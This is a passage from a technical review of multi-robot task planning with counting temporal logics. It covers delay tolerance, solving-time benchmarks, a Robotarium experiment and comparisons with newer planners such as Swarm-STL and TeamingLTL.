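### Waiting for the slowest robot

For delays of at most one step, the robots can follow these paths without communicating, provided that no robot enters a cell that another occupied one step earlier. For longer delays, Sahin and colleagues add two rules for the robots to follow during the run:

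- If two paths share a cell, the robot scheduled to use it later waits until the other has moved on.
- No robot starts the next coarse step until all the robots have finished the current one.

Together, these rules preserve the specification and prevent collisions for any τ, even an unknown one. To rule out deadlock, in which robots wait for each other forever, the paper relies on an earlier result by Ma, Kumar and Koenig. In a simulation where each robot had a 30% chance of a delay at every step, the robots completed their tasks without colliding. The amount of computation needed for planning doesn't depend on τ, because the integer program only solves the case τ = 1.

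In exchange, all the robots must be able to communicate and to wait in any cell for as long as necessary. Wheeled robots in a warehouse can usually do both, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and robots in a collapsed building may lose radio contact. The second rule also slows the whole fleet to the pace of its slowest robot at each coarse step, and if one robot breaks down completely, the others wait for ever.

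Sahin and Ozay (2020), in *From Drinking Philosophers to Wandering Robots*, object to fixed waiting orders for a similar reason: a robot that slows down can hold up every robot scheduled behind it. They let the order change as the robots move. Each pair of robots has a token for every cell that both their paths visit, and a robot may enter a shared cell only if it holds all its tokens for that cell. If robots collected tokens for only one cell at a time, two robots crossing the same two cells in opposite directions could each enter one and block the other. So in the simplest safe version, a robot must collect the tokens for every shared cell up to the next cell that only it uses. No robot needs to know how fast the others are. This method guarantees that the robots reach the ends of their paths without collisions, but not that five of them are in A at the same time.

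### Shifting whole trajectories

Signal temporal logic puts time limits on the temporal operators and can refer to measured quantities such as distance. For example, a formula can require two robots to stay within a metre of each other from step 6 to step 9. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas, 2022) defines asynchronous temporal robustness for such requirements as the largest number of steps by which one can shift each signal, earlier or later and independently of the others, without changing whether the requirement holds. In the paper's example, two waves have to stay close together from step 145 to step 155. They still do if both shift by the same amount, up to 12 steps, but if they shift separately the limit is 3.

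Yu, Yin and Lindemann (2023), in *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints*, compute plans that withstand such shifts. A shift stays the same for the whole run, as when a train leaves four minutes late and stays four minutes late. They point out that the earlier work by Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay also covers robots that pause or speed up along the way.

Their method is both sound and complete, which the robust counting method is only in special cases. But it has to check combinations of shifts, and even after removing duplicates, one requirement that applies from step 0 to step T can need

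(T + 1)Θᴺ − T(Θ − 1)ᴺ

constraints, where Θ is the number of possible shifts for each of the N robots. With T = 20 and shifts of −1, 0 or 1, that makes 109 constraints for two robots and 1,219,549 for ten. The counting method escapes this growth because it can find each robot's worst case separately. A limit on the distance between two robots doesn't split up in this way, since whether one robot's delay matters depends on where the other one is.

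## Solving times, the test on real robots and comparisons by other groups

Finding each robot's worst case separately keeps the robust program small enough to write down, but solving it can still take hours. The longest solving time in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* is nine and a half hours, for ten robots on a grid of 100 cells.

### An emergency with eight requirements

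The task is a fuller version of the emergency response from 2017. At each step, a robot can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. A and C are neighbourhoods, B is the fragile bridge, F marks charging stations and D marks inaccessible areas. There are eight requirements:

- □¬[D, 1]: no robot ever enters an inaccessible area.
- □¬[B, 3]: there are never more than two robots on the bridge.
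- [□◇F, 10]: every robot keeps returning to a charging station.
- □◇[A, 5] and □◇[C, 5]: again and again, at least half the robots are in A, and likewise in C.
- □◇¬[A, 1] and □◇¬[C, 1]: again and again, A is empty, and likewise C.
- ¬[B, 1] U ([B₁, 1] ∧ [B₂, 1]): the bridge stays empty until robots are inspecting it from both sides at once.

The robots must also avoid colliding with each other, and the horizon is 35 steps. Only the charging requirement needs cLTL+, but that rules out the aggregate encoding.

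In the plan for τ = 0, A is empty only at step 16, and enough robots are in C only at step 18. Two robots first inspect the bridge from both sides at step 11, and another robot drives onto it in the same step. If one robot is a step late, any of these requirements could fail.

The plan for τ = 2 leaves more room for robots to be out of step with each other. At least five robots are in A from step 1 to step 3 and in C from step 20 to step 22. During each gathering the other neighbourhood is empty, which meets one of the requirements to clear an area. Two robots inspect the bridge at step 11, and no robot drives onto it until step 13. This two-step wait is the minimum the bound requires. When the first robot reaches step 13, every other robot has reached at least step 11, so both inspectors have arrived.

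### The test in the Robotarium

Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay ran the τ = 2 plan on ground robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech that outside researchers can use remotely. The robots used feedback from an overhead camera to stay on their paths and did not communicate with each other. With delays limited to two steps, they completed their tasks without colliding.

The soundness proof already covers every execution within that limit, so one more success adds little evidence for the logic. The experiment is more useful as a test of the proof's assumptions, because it shows that real robots can carry out the moves in the transition system, at least in a laboratory where a camera supplies their positions. A warehouse could install such cameras, but robots in a collapsed building would have to locate themselves.

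The paper describes one experiment and gives no success rate over repeated runs. It also does not report running the τ = 0 plan on the same robots, which would have shown whether delays in practice are enough to make that plan fail.

### Ten robots and three encodings

The team measured all the solving times in the paper on a laptop with a 2.5 GHz Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory, using the commercial solver Gurobi, and averaged each over five runs. They started from the emergency task with ten robots, a horizon of 35 and τ = 0, and changed one of these numbers at a time.

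They compared the general encoding, which tracks each robot cell by cell, with the version for continuous motion and with a special one for grids. The grid encoding records the robot's row and column separately, so on a 10 × 10 grid it needs 20 variables per robot and step instead of 100, but it only works if robots move horizontally or vertically. Here are some of the times, in seconds:

| Robots | Horizon | τ | General | Grid | Continuous |
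|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 72 |
| 6 | 35 | 0 | 34 | 18 | 86 |
| 8 | 35 | 0 | 1,975 | 155 | 2,286 |
| 10 | 35 | 0 | 992 | 265 | 132 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 390 | 854 | 109 |
| 10 | 60 | 0 | 3,828 | 266 | 441 |
| 10 | 35 | 1 | 9,367 | 508 | 829 |
| 10 | 35 | 2 | 34,222 | 324 | 18,234 |

With the general encoding, solving takes about nine times as long when tolerating a delay of one step as when tolerating none, and about 34 times as long for two steps. The bounds on the program's size grow only in proportion to τ, so size doesn't predict solving time well.

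Solving times don't always rise with the number of robots or the length of the horizon. The general encoding took twice as long for eight robots as for ten, and the grid encoding took longer for a horizon of 30 than for one of 60. One likely reason is that the solver stops at the first correct plan it finds, which may happen early or late in the search. A longer horizon makes the program bigger but also allows more plans, so one of them may be easier to find. The paper gives only averages, not the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell such effects from chance.

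At τ = 2, the grid encoding took 324 seconds, about a hundredth of the time the general encoding took. A warehouse with ten robots on a grid could therefore get a delay-tolerant plan in under six minutes. The paper reports no robust plan for more than ten robots, so it is unknown whether fifty could get one that quickly.

### Five hundred robots

The evidence for "hundreds of robots" comes from a different experiment, with identical robots and a cLTL specification. Instead of a grid, the map is a random graph in which each possible move between two states exists with probability 0.25. Half of the states carry the label s₁, where all the robots start, and the other half carry s₂. Three goal regions, g₁ to g₃, each contain a tenth of the states, picked at random. The specification is

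◇□[s₂, N/2] ∧ □◇[g₁, N/3] ∧ □◇[g₂, N/3] ∧ □◇[g₃, N/3].

From some point on, at least half the robots must always be in s₂, and at least a third must gather in each goal region again and again. The times are again in seconds:

| Robots | Horizon | Aggregate encoding | General encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10.86 | 2.64 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.12 | 5.87 |
| 50 | 20 | 8.99 | 56.13 |
| 500 | 20 | 12.72 | No plan within 60 minutes |
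| 10 | 40 | 26.84 | 5.32 |
| 10 | 60 | 60.93 | 7.87 |

Going from 10 robots to 500 adds less than two seconds to the aggregate encoding's solving time. This strongly supports the claim that its solving time hardly depends on the number of robots, at least for this task.

For 10 or 20 robots, however, the general encoding is faster, as expected on a map with so many moves. The preprint doesn't give the number of states in the graph, but if there were 100, the aggregate encoding would have fewer variables only for groups of more than about 25 robots. Tripling the horizon also slowed the aggregate encoding more, making solving take almost six times as long, compared with three times for the general encoding.

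The task is also easier than the emergency response for reasons unrelated to the encoding. It has no upper limits, no "until" and no rule against collisions. With 500 robots, at least 167 have to be in a goal region at once, so many of them must share a state unless the region is very large. Distances are also shorter, since a robot can reach almost any state on a random graph of 100 states in two moves, whereas crossing a 10 × 10 grid from corner to corner takes 18.

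The 500 robots are identical, move in perfect synchrony and cross a random graph. The plans that tolerate delays are for ten robots on a grid, and they come from encodings that track each robot. These are separate results, so they don't show that a plan for 500 robots that tolerates delays of up to two steps can be found in 13 seconds.

### A larger map

Sahin and colleagues used a 30 × 30 grid to test the hierarchical method, which starts with a coarse plan on a simplified map. They took the floor plan from a 2017 paper by Shoukry and colleagues, whose rival method combines logical search with convex optimisation. All the robots had to meet repeatedly in one region, and at least half of them had to meet in each of two others.

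The hierarchical method took an average of 93 seconds for 4 robots, 802 for 10 and 1,727 for 12 over ten trials. The rival method took 444 seconds for 4 robots and could not solve the problem within 30 minutes for more than 5. The comparison is not exact, because the rival method plans continuous motion and the hierarchical method only plans moves between cells. The non-hierarchical counting method timed out in every case, even with 4 robots, because there were many cells and they required a long horizon.

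A more complicated task slowed the hierarchical method only moderately. Sahin and colleagues added a rule that one of the meeting places must stay empty until two other regions each contain a robot at the same time. This raised the solving time for 12 robots to 2,109 seconds. When they also turned a random fifth of the cells into obstacles, the solving time barely changed, to 2,115 seconds.

The hierarchy thus allows a map nine times as large as the emergency grid, but it helps little when robots are added. The original task took 19 times as long to solve with 12 robots as with 4.

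### A cheaper plan on the same grid

An outside group has since tested the hierarchical method on its own grid. Luo and Zavlanos (2021), in *Temporal Logic Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, object that the counting papers guarantee only a feasible plan and ignore its efficiency. The counting program does not distinguish between a plan in which robots wander before meeting and one in which they go straight there. One could add an objective for the solver to minimise, but it would then have to keep searching after finding its first correct plan.

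Their own method turns the specification into an automaton, a graph that records how much of the task the group has completed. At first it ignores everything the robots must avoid, such as entering a region too early, and divides the remaining subtasks among them with an integer program similar to those used to plan delivery routes. It applies the prohibitions only when it computes the robots' paths. Both stages look for efficient solutions, but the method doesn't guarantee the most efficient plan.

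For the comparison, Luo and Zavlanos used the more complicated task, with a fifth of the cells as obstacles, and ran the published code of the hierarchical method. These are averages over ten trials:

| Robots | Cost, Luo and Zavlanos | Cost, hierarchical | Seconds, Luo and Zavlanos | Seconds, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 271 | 944 | 62 | 77 |
| 8 | 513 | 1,819 | 125 | 335 |
| 12 | 795 | 2,217 | 187 | 704 |
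| 16 | 1,080 | 2,726 | 502 | 1,136 |
| 30 | 2,509 | No plan within 2 hours | 4,072 | No plan within 2 hours |

The hierarchical method's plans cost 2.5 to 3.5 times as much, which is a serious drawback for battery-powered robots. The difference in speed is small for 4 robots but clear for 8 or more.

For 12 robots, the hierarchical method needed a third of the time that Sahin and colleagues reported for the same kind of task. Luo and Zavlanos also got it to work for 16 robots, four more than in the original tests, so a slow computer can't explain the result.

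Another of Luo and Zavlanos's tasks requires at least half the robots to meet in one region, A, and then the same robots to meet in another, B. cLTL+ cannot express this directly. The formula [a ∧ ◇b, m] requires m robots to be in A together and each of them to visit B later, but not necessarily at the same time. To guarantee the second meeting, the user would have to choose the group in advance. Luo and Zavlanos solved the task for 32 robots in 1,887 seconds. Letting robots stand still when a subtask didn't involve them cut this to 778 seconds, but in three of ten trials the idle robots got in the way and the method found no plan.

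This comparison doesn't include the aggregate encoding, so it has no bearing on the 500-robot result. It also doesn't measure how well either method's plans withstand delays.

### Counts in more recent planners

More recent methods also specify tasks by numbers of robots, but they were compared with other baselines, so their solving times don't show whether they are faster or slower than cLTL.

In *Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Liu, Majcherczyk and Pecora (2025) of Amazon Robotics use an ordinary path planner to prepare one or more routes for each robot. An integer program then chooses among these routes and decides how far along its route each robot should be at certain times. A counting formula has a list of L statements and a number m, and is true if at least m of the statements are true. It follows the same negation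 rule as in cLTL+, with L in place of N.

In one test, nine robots had to cross a bridge that could hold three at a time. The method took 3.1 seconds to find the plan that finished soonest. An older gradient-based method took 130 seconds, even though Liu and colleagues let it ignore collisions. Minimising the finishing time also answers the objection about cost, although the plan can only be as good as the routes prepared beforehand. These plans end at a fixed time, unlike cLTL plans. If a robot falls behind, a check at the next scheduled time can reveal this before the specification fails, provided no robot has run too far ahead. The team leaves replanning to future work.

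In *Swarm-STL*, Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2025) also count how many robots meet a condition, but they plan for whole swarms. They represent each swarm by a centre and an ellipse around its members, so the amount of planning depends on the number of swarms. With four swarms, planning took between 36 and 45 seconds, whether there were four robots in total or eight. A baseline that plans for each robot needed 0.6 seconds for four robots and 141 seconds for six, and found no plan for seven within 15 minutes.

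In a larger demonstration, swarms of 5, 15, 20 and 30 robots had to reach four goals that needed 5, 10, 20 and 25 robots, and the method chose which swarm to send to each goal. It counts a goal as reached only if a single swarm there is large enough, so two swarms of 15 would not satisfy a goal that needs 25 robots. The aggregate encoding does not have this restriction, because it can split and recombine groups at every step.

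Replacing one long formula with a hierarchy of short ones can also make a large problem manageable. Luo and Liu (2024) do this in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, and report plans for up to 30 robots in about three minutes. Their setting doesn't cover requirements such as five robots meeting in A, because each task needs only one robot.

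All these methods fix the plans before the robots set off, and the plans then stay the same unless someone replans. Fawcett and Konidaris (2026), in *Teaming Linear Temporal Logic*, instead compute controllers that react to what the robots sense. For example, one controller sends a robot to the recycling point once it has picked up a can. Their language, TeamingLTL, has a count operator. The formula □4w requires at least four checkout lanes in a shop to be open at all times, and they used it to show that six cashiers' preferred breaks would leave too few lanes open. They also demonstrated the can-collecting controller on physical robots.

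Before computing a controller, they translate each count back into ordinary LTL, which gives up the main advantage of the counting program. They could handle up to eight robots before the computing time became too long.

STL-GO, a logic for robots linked by networks, counts each robot's neighbours. A rule might require every drone to stay in contact with at least two others. cLTL can't express this directly, because whether two drones are in contact depends on both their positions. In *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO*, Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues (2026) give two ways of computing plans from such rules, one with an integer program and one with a solver for logical constraints. They compare the two on a search-and-rescue task for drones and a grid-world task. They also compare the specifications with HyperLTL, a logic that relates several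 paths to each other, in which the same rules are longer or need a more complicated mixture of "for all" and "there exists".
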